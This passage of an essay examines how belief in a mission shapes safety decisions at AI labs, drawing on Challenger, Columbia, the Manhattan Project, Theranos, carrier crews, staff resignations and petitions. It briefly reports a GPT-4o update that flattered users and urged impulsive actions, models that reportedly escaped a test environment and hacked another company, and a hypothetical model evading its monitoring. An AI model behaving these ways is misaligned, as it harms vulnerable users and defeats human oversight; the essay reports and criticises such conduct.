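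The team also made mistakes. Its software had been validated on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. They concluded that the foam strike did not threaten the flight, and Rocha accepted that conclusion, though most of the engineers still wanted the pictures. On February 1, Columbia broke up on its way home and its seven astronauts died.

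Ham had also said that nothing could be done even if the images showed damage. But the board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but conceivable if managers had understood the danger within the first week. People who believe they can't fix a problem have no reason to look for it. Kaplan's view that nobody would benefit from a pause by Anthropic could have the same effect on a lab's testing if staff came to think that no result would change the schedule.

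The Columbia accident board gave belief in the mission a much larger role than the Challenger commission had. It traced NASA's "can-do" culture to the Apollo moon landings, which left employees with an image of the agency as a "perfect place". In the board's view, managers who tried to preserve that image lost the ability to accept criticism and rejected the advice of one outside panel after another. Staff worked hard to find spare days in the schedule and received praise for each one, but nobody wanted to be the one to say a date was impossible. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to an important launch for the International Space Station. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that this was not true in practice.

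The Columbia accident happened despite the shuttle workforce's dedication. Rear Admiral Turcotte, a board member who had spent a lot of time with the workers, said they were "working their hearts out", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. But the board's own findings also support other explanations. The shuttle budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and by then any delay also disrupted the space station. NASA had the same pride during the Apollo era, when it was, in the board's view, highly successful in many respects. Pride seems to have done the most damage once NASA no longer had the money and time to match its self-image. NASA later created an independent technical authority, partly to keep safety decisions away from people responsible for the schedule.

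### The Manhattan Project: when the rival dropped out

The comparative-safety belief has a close historical parallel in the Manhattan Project, the American-led program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The project is therefore a rare test of what people with this motive do when their rival turns out not to be competing.

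Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos so that the Allies could deter Hitler. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut to a bomb, as he explained in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building one, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

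Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, gave several reasons why other scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right and preferred to postpone the debate about the bomb until after the first test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

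Only the argument about Japan appealed to a mission, and that mission was not the one that had brought these scientists to Los Alamos. Under the earlier decision rule, anyone building the bomb only because of Germany should have been ready to stop, since the risk from the rival had nearly vanished. It seems that people committed to a project can find a new reason for it when the old one disappears. This is a serious warning about the comparative-safety belief, because an AI lab that fell behind a careful rival, or left a reckless one far behind, might also find a new reason to continue.

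When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was fabricated, but he still had to agree not to discuss why he was leaving, so his colleagues had no chance to respond to his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. Other scientists raised objections inside the project. In July 1945, seventy people at its Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging limits on the use of the bomb against Japan, but it never reached President Truman.

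Rotblat was describing other people's motives from memory, forty years later. Many of them may not have learned until Germany surrendered in May 1945 that it had no bomb. But everyone knew it by then, and the work continued to the first test ten weeks later. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, whether or not it was a good one. Rotblat also wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

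### Theranos: doubt as disloyalty

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Several employees noticed that the tests were unreliable, but the company launched them publicly in 2013. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, testified at Holmes's trial that he had warned her shortly before the launch that the tests weren't ready.

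In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee whose grandfather sat on the board, emailed the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, about failed quality checks and misleading accuracy figures. The journalist John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's president, Sunny Balwani, replied and belittled Shultz's grasp of statistics. Shultz resigned, and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers in the dispute that followed. His colleague Erika Cheung, who had also reported failed quality checks, left and later wrote to federal regulators, whose inspectors found that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy.

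Theranos dealt with doubt partly by appealing to belief in its mission. In Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), Holmes tells employees that she is building a religion and that anyone who doesn't believe should leave. If staff accept that, questioning a potassium test means questioning whether they belong at the company. Yet Theranos is a poor guide to sincere organizations, because juries convicted both Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. Executives who are deceiving investors have reason to silence critics whether or not they believe in the mission. For AI labs, the case mainly shows how leaders can use a mission to silence critics, but not how often sincere belief has that effect.

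### Why people persist with failing decisions

Honest leaders can cling to a bad decision. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after signs that it is failing. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen one division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. They gave it about $9 million when a predecessor had made the failed choice.

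Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined decades of such research in a 2012 meta-analysis. People persisted more when they were personally responsible for the original decision, when they had already spent more on it, and when failure threatened their self-image. They persisted less when they had information about what else they could do with the money. Most of this research used imaginary investments, and it did not test belief in a moral mission.

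NASA managers bore personal responsibility for the earlier decisions to keep flying. Mulloy, who argued for launching Challenger, had signed the earlier waivers himself. A few months before Columbia's flight, Ham had attended the review that judged it safe to keep flying after an earlier foam strike. She called its reasoning "lousy" in an email during the mission, but she hadn't questioned it at the meeting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that people who now called foam a danger would be contradicting a consensus that many of them had helped to reach. None of this proves escalation of commitment, since a manager who honestly misread the earlier flights would have made the same choices.

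At an AI lab, the executives who approve an expensive training run often also decide whether to release the model. If they see themselves as the careful people in the industry, a bad test result threatens their self-image as well as their budget. Belief in the mission should therefore make them even more reluctant to change course, but nobody has tested this.

### Famous disasters are a biased sample

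These four cases are famous because something went badly wrong or because one man did something unusual. No commission investigates a launch that would have failed if engineers hadn't delayed it. Such cases therefore can't show whether committed organizations ignore warnings more often than others do.

Looking only at disasters can even make conviction seem dangerous when it actually makes organizations safer. Suppose 1,000 organizations doing dangerous work each receive one serious warning. The work attracts believers, so 900 of the organizations strongly believe in their mission and 100 don't. If the committed ones heed 90% of warnings and the others heed 70%, the committed ones ignore 90 warnings and the others ignore 30. Three quarters of the resulting disasters would then happen at committed organizations, even though each of them was more likely to heed its warning.

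NASA heeded many warnings. The day before Challenger's last flight, managers called off a launch because of high crosswinds. In 2002, NASA grounded the whole fleet after routine maintenance on one shuttle revealed technical problems, and the Columbia board thought it had handled the problems well. The wind case is especially telling because many of the same people, in the same hurry, made the fatal decision within a day of it. They already knew how to judge crosswinds, but there was no agreed limit for the hazard they accepted when they launched.

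### Aircraft carriers, where a junior sailor can stop the work

Some committed organizations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s, found that even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish the person for being wrong.

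The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the commander held a ceremony to praise the seaman for reporting his mistake.

Carrier crews are about as committed to their mission as NASA's engineers were, so commitment doesn't explain why the two organizations handled warnings differently. Part of the explanation is that a sailor can stop operations first and explain afterwards, whereas Boisjoly and Rocha had to win an argument before anything stopped. But NASA also claimed that any employee could halt an operation, and that formal right was not enough at an agency where people saw others praised for saving time and never for delaying work.

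The size of the request doesn't explain the difference either. Thiokol's first suggestion on the afternoon before the launch was to wait until noon or later the next day, and photographing Columbia would have interrupted some experiments. These were small sacrifices. What made them hard to grant was what they implied about everything else:

| Case | What the objectors wanted | Immediate sacrifice | What granting it would have implied |
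|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Wait for warmer weather | Hours or days | A temperature limit could stop many winter launches |
| Columbia | Photograph the wing | Some time for experiments | Foam might be dangerous, so the next flight might have to wait |
| Theranos | Hold back unreliable tests | A later launch | The company's main product did not work |
| Aircraft carrier | Find the missing tool | An interruption to flying | Nothing beyond the missing tool |

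Halting operations on an aircraft carrier rarely calls the ship's purpose into question, but halting a deployment at an AI lab could easily raise doubts about the lab's mission. If a model evades its monitoring in a few tests, a two-week delay to investigate is a minor setback, but the finding may mean that the lab's safety methods won't work on the next model either. Leaders whose mission depends on those methods may resist the delay because of what they might learn. I think this is the most useful comparison for AI labs, although it is an interpretation of only a handful of cases.

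Aircraft carriers are a biased sample too, because researchers chose them for their good record. Other organizations may have given junior staff the same authority and had accidents anyway. A flight deck crew is also much closer to the danger, since the person who ignores a loose tool may be standing next to the engine. By contrast, most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm will never have met anyone at the lab.

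### Whether the lesson applies to new technology

One objection to comparing AI labs with carrier crews is that the crews repeat known tasks. A crew may land dozens of planes in a day, and generations of sailors have learned what can go wrong. Crews also find out quickly whether a stop was justified. Each system a lab trains is new, and staff may disagree about whether a strange result is a sign of danger, a fluke or a fault in the test. If any employee could stop a release over any strange result, the lab might never release anything, and managers would soon ignore the warnings.

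Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too novel to learn from older industries. They argue that accidents usually come from incentives, constant hurry and a culture of "no bad news", which are as common in software as they were in aerospace. That seems right about organizations, but they also decline to treat hypothetical future AI systems as a source of catastrophe, which is what many people at the labs fear. Their argument is therefore stronger for the faults of today's products than for a new capability that nobody has seen.

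The objection also applies to some of a lab's work more than the rest. Some tasks are repetitive, such as checking that monitoring is switched on, that the required tests have run, and that nobody changed the model after the tests. An engineer can recognize a failure in any of these as easily as a sailor can recognize a missing tool, so a right to stop work could operate in much the same way. Judging whether a new model is dangerous is much more like Boisjoly's problem the night before the launch. He knew the shuttle was leaving the range of past experience but couldn't prove what would happen.

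The shuttle's history suggests that novelty calls for more caution. The Challenger commission thought that NASA's managers might have forgotten, partly because of past success, that the shuttle was still in development. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight program when the shuttle returned to service in 1988, said the agency would always have to treat it as a test program. In a test program, the people who want to proceed have to show that doing so is safe, so an engineer who says "we have no data this cold" has given a sufficient reason to wait.

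## Hiring, resignations and collective pressure from staff

Whether anyone at a lab objects to a release depends partly on who chose to work there and who has already quit. Two social science theories describe how these choices change an organization.

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations fill up with similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that seem to share their goals, managers hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who don't fit tend to leave. The staff become more alike even if nobody changes their mind. In 1998, Schneider and colleagues compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 organizations and found that managers resembled their own colleagues more than they would by chance. This is a correlation in personality, so it is only indirect evidence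 about beliefs.

Hiring for belief in the mission can make a lab more or less willing to pause, depending on which belief it selects for. Employees who fear catastrophe should be more likely to notice danger and object, while those who think AI is safest in their own lab's hands should be less likely to see stopping as an option. A lab that selects for both beliefs could end up with employees who fear catastrophe but agree that the lab has to keep going.

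The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Loyalty keeps them there longer and gives them a reason to complain. Leaders have to take complaints more seriously if they know the critics could leave.

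Hirschman also discussed organizations whose work continues to affect people after they quit. A researcher who resigns from an AI lab is still affected by whatever it releases. She may therefore stay for fear that things would get worse without her, or leave in protest and oppose the lab from outside.

Both theories allow for effects in either direction:

| What staff do | How it could make a pause more likely | How it could make a pause less likely |
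|---|---|---|
| Join for the mission | Most of the staff fear catastrophe and watch for it | Most of the staff agree that their lab has to stay ahead |
| Leave quietly | Leaders slow down to keep the critics who remain | Nobody who remains is inclined to object |
| Leave with a public warning | Colleagues, journalists and regulators learn what is wrong | Leaders dismiss the critic as an outsider |
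| Stay out of loyalty | They object, and leaders fear losing them | They keep finding reasons to put up with more |

### Hiring people who would accept a pause

Anthropic selects for belief in its mission more openly than most companies. According to Meyer's *Mission as Management*, every candidate goes through a culture interview, whatever the job, and only employees who have completed training in the company's culture may conduct one. Amodei has said he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

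Anthropic asks job candidates whether they would be willing to lose the value of their stock if the company decided not to release models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe, according to a profile in *TIME* and to Meyer, who repeats it. A candidate who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) remembered a harsher version, in which the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Two former employees told Axios that the question had not always been part of the interview, though posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

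A candidate risks nothing by saying yes, and some people pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. Suppose 40% of applicants would actually accept the loss. If 95% of them say yes, and 60% of the others do too, hiring only people who say yes raises the share of hires who would accept it to just 51%. If only 10% of the others said yes, the share would be 86%. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Future applicants can read that post and prepare a better answer.

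The question also tests only whether someone would accept a pause that their leaders had chosen. That person might never ask for a pause that their leaders opposed, so the interview is less suited to finding staff who would start one.

A shared mission can also remove the disagreements that lead to objections. Olson argues in a February 2026 column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, that the mission eliminates internal friction and has helped roughly 2,000 employees launch more than 30 products and features in one month. Daniel Freeman, who moved to Anthropic from Google, told *TIME* that competitors contain fiefs that are "low-key at war with each other", and that Anthropic had never felt like that. Bergemann and Aven found that members of close-knit teams report outsiders more readily than they report teammates, so rivalry between departments might produce more safety objections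 than harmony does.

Rapid growth works against this selection. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's headcount above 5,000 by November 2026. If Olson's figure for February is also right, more than half the staff had been there for less than a year. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, before most of these newcomers arrived, so they can't fully explain that decision.

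The pool of applicants may be changing too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. People who think so are unlikely to apply. Anthropic could then keep hiring people who fear AI, but few who distrust Anthropic.

### How concern moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after a split that began in late 2020. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a role. OpenAI lost people who would probably have objected to a risky release, and it gained a competitor. This is a serious drawback of leaving in an industry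 where people justify their haste by pointing to rivals.

OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time before he resigned. He then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, told *Fortune* in August that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

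Schneider's model predicts this kind of sorting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought much of it had happened by 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well. This is one person's impression of two large companies, but if he is right, and if fear of catastrophe were enough to make a lab stop, Anthropic should by now be much more willing to pause than OpenAI.

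Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI and criticized it could lose a lot of money. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to forfeit shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms.

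Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Such agreements let employees leave but suppress their criticism. The lab loses a critic, and the people who stay never learn why that person left, as happened when Rotblat left Los Alamos. *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024) reported that in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection for people who speak up.

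Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and wrote that the company seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. The leader of OpenAI's robotics team resigned the same year over a deal with the Pentagon, Meyer reports. Neither dispute was about whether a model was too dangerous to release, so they offer little direct evidence about pauses. But people who quit over advertising or military contracts would probably also have objected to an unsafe launch, and they no longer work at OpenAI.

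### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same week as Hitzig. In his letter he described how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote that he was proud of his work there, that the world faced several connected crises besides AI, and that he wanted to study poetry. He didn't describe a warning that Anthropic had ignored, so his letter is evidence of little more than unease.

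Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the AI industry. He had researched how to train models for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He said its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that people's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. In the earlier decision rule, excessive fear would mean overestimating t, the risk if a rival leads.

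Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic. He gave a high estimate of the risk of extinction, which would seem to support stopping, but later clarified that he was worried about future systems that can improve themselves and thought current models posed little risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets the exchange as a disagreement over whether the reasoning about rivals was good enough to work under, which Hubinger still believed and Coxon no longer did.

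Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. If so, a lack of fear among leaders doesn't explain why labs keep going. The main disagreement at Anthropic seems to be about whether leaving the race would help. When someone like Coxon resigns, the remaining staff are, as a group, almost as worried about AI as before but less doubtful about racing.

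If a few employees who doubt that their lab has to stay ahead resign, objections to an unsafe release could become much less likely. Suppose eight people review such a release. Three are doubters, each with a 40% chance of objecting, and the other five each have a 5% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person objects is about 83%. If two of the doubters quit and the lab replaces them with people like the other five, the chance falls to 58%, even though nobody has become less honest or careful.

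Despite this loss, Coxon helped build public pressure from outside the company. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which the heads of the AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown. In November he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Such pressure may eventually lead to rules that make labs pause, but he can no longer take part in a release review.

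### The case for joining or staying

Some people join a lab while holding views very close to Coxon's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives advanced AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, develop superintelligence with today's knowledge. He joined Anthropic anyway to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

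Carlsmith argues that frontier labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also thinks someone can do good at a company that is bad for the world overall, because the difference that person makes is what counts. On this view, whether a worried researcher should stay depends on who would replace her. If the replacement would be less likely to object, her staying makes a pause more likely, even if she objects only once in several years.

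He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally now, but he can imagine a time when it should drop out of the race. He says joining could backfire because working among people who agree with each other could change his views, and his presence could lead others to trust the company too much. He also worries that too much of the AI safety community's talent already works there. To protect his independence, he agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could write freely about AI outside his work for the company, and he wrote that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave.

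Hirschman recognized that people who stay in an organization to prevent something worse can become trapped, because they feel more needed as it deteriorates. The condition Carlsmith set in advance is a sensible defense, but it concerns his freedom to write. An employee who wanted to avoid accepting one risky release after another would need a similar condition about releases, and would do well to share it with a friend outside the lab.

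### Whether shares explain who stays

Money is a simpler explanation for why worried people keep working. Fortune (2026) predicted that Anthropic's stock market listing would create unprecedented wealth for its staff, and the company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000. An executive with $2 billion would lose $200 million, and would probably have far more influence over the decision to pause.

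Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees don't own their shares outright until they vest at six months. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. But he kept equity in OpenAI, and by leaving early he gave up less than a long-serving colleague would have. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and Axios presumes that their stock had vested.

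Money and belief aren't easy to separate. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Meyer reports, and some employees have promised shares to charity. If a pause lowered the share price, they would have less money to give to causes they care about, so they have a moral reason to dislike a pause as well as a selfish one. Some employees also say their friends, colleagues and prestigious jobs bias them more than their shares do. That is plausible, but people are poor judges of their own motives.

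A lab could use vesting dates to help judge whether equity or belief in the mission does more to keep staff quiet. If equity does more, objections and resignations should become more common just after shares vest, even though nothing about the models has changed. If belief does more, the date should make little difference.

### When OpenAI's staff overruled its board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, a director who had backed the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week.

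Both sides appealed to the mission. The employees complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The directors understood the mission as benefiting humanity, which OpenAI could in principle do even if it failed as a company. The employees seem to have thought that the mission depended on OpenAI surviving. That view is close to the comparative-safety belief, and it led them to oppose the people with the formal authority to stop the company.

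But the board had not ordered a pause. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. Staff may also have signed for reasons other than belief in the mission. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, many were loyal to Altman, and refusing must have been hard once most colleagues had signed. Because over 90% of the company signed, comparing signers with non-signers would reveal little about which motive mattered most.

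The letter does show that staff can reverse a decision made by a lab's leadership. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a sudden pause could provoke a similar backlash. The researchers who make models more capable tend to have the highest status at a lab, and a pause would leave them with the least to do. If they left for a rival, they would take their knowledge with them, which would raise q, the chance in the decision rule that the pause gives a rival the lead.

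The essay recommends warning staff early, planning other projects for them and offering paid time off. A reader added that labs should pay people mostly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped. Another reader thought the problem was smaller than it looks, because software companies often move large teams to new work and fairly few researchers would need new projects. Anthropic's interview question addresses the same danger, since staff who have already accepted that they might lose their shares should be less likely to revolt.

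Staff can also use their power to stop work. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The employees objected to a military use rather than an unsafe model, but their moral conviction led them to push for a halt, and they had a specific contract to oppose.

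### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of rival labs jointly petitioned for a US-backed international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote in the petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that society may "need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The incident also led OpenAI to pause some training.

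The signers did not ask any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." The signers' public comments, which akrolsmir copied, are more varied. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it pressure labs to cut corners. Only 70 of the 1,134 people on that list left a comment, so the rest may think differently.

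The share of staff who signed is also uncertain, because Trask's figure of 9.8% for Anthropic relies on LinkedIn, which listed 5,567 employees. A month later, Fortune put the number of employees at more than 2,500, which would mean about a fifth of the company had signed. The ranking of the labs probably doesn't change, because Olson described OpenAI's workforce as twice the size of Anthropic's, roughly the same ratio as on LinkedIn.

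Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signers were not challenging their employers. Amodei signed, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Signing therefore required little sacrifice from most employees and put little pressure on management. But people at each lab could now see how many of their competitors shared their worry. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that everyone else wants to slow down.

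The petition is compatible with both hypotheses about conviction. A limit on every lab would stop rivals from using a pause to take the lead, so q would fall close to zero. Even someone who firmly believes that their own lab is the safest could support that. But a signer who accepts that no lab can stop alone can also use that belief as a reason to refuse when a colleague asks to delay next week's launch. Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all signed. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and Hubinger defended staying, so signing the petition doesn't show what someone will do when the decision is their own.

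A conditional pledge would reveal more about why researchers keep working. They could promise to stop work on the most capable models once, say, half of their counterparts at every leading lab had made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop alone, so people who hesitate only because of rivals should be willing to sign. If few signed, something else would be keeping researchers at work, such as money, curiosity or the hope of what AI could do. The pledge might raise antitrust problems, which Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects from any coordinated slowdown.

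## AI launches that went ahead despite internal doubts

Companies have released several AI products after employees expressed doubts about them. The public record usually shows what the objectors knew and why the company said it went ahead, but rarely what the decision-makers believed. Belief in the mission is therefore only one possible explanation for these launches, alongside simpler ones such as a deadline, a rival's product or a good test score.

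### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI has expert testers talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and traced the objection to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

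The two accounts differ on how specific the internal warnings were. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion stayed outside the formal tests. The difference matters because ignoring a specific warning that the model flatters people is harder to excuse than ignoring a feeling that something is off.

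The testers had only their impressions to set against favorable test results. The update, known internally as HH, had done well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The newsletter Interconnects points out that models often seem odd during development, so testers can easily doubt their own judgment.

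Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI doesn't name whoever made the final decision in its account. It describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and says it launched because of the positive signals from users. The people with doubts had to prove their case, as the engineers did the night before Challenger's launch.

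The user data could not show whether the testers' complaint was right, because OpenAI had also used users' approval to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to write the kinds of responses that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The A/B test then measured users' approval again, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on it.

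To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the others. A warning from testers then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%. If managers think a good A/B test result is four times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one, a good result will bring their estimate back down to about 5%. But if the fault is flattery, users will like the faulty version at least as much, so the estimate should stay at 17% or higher.

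OpenAI watched the release for two days, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches if a model behaved badly, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was online for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

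Trust in metrics explains the decision well, and the metrics were partly commercial. Turley recalled that tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial when it began in early 2023, because researchers asked why usage mattered. The company then hired thousands of people, many from technology firms that try to keep users on their screens. This history fits better with OpenAI's original mission having lost influence over its products than with belief in the mission having silenced the testers.

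Belief in the mission may still have made the launch easier to accept. Altman defends iterative deployment, which treats a release as a way to find problems and a quick rollback as evidence that the policy works. OpenAI similarly argues in its account that real-world use reveals faults its tests miss. But a company with no mission could make the same argument about a photo app, so this alone does not show that belief in the mission influenced the launch.

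OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence on chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether to let Replika, a companion app, use the technology, and the two companies eventually parted ways. If the warnings contributed to that split, OpenAI acted on them when doing so meant losing one customer. The stakes were much higher by October 2025, when Turley told all staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

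### One week to test GPT-4o

The original GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use a new procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Three people told the *Washington Post*, in an article republished by the *Sun Journal*, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders.

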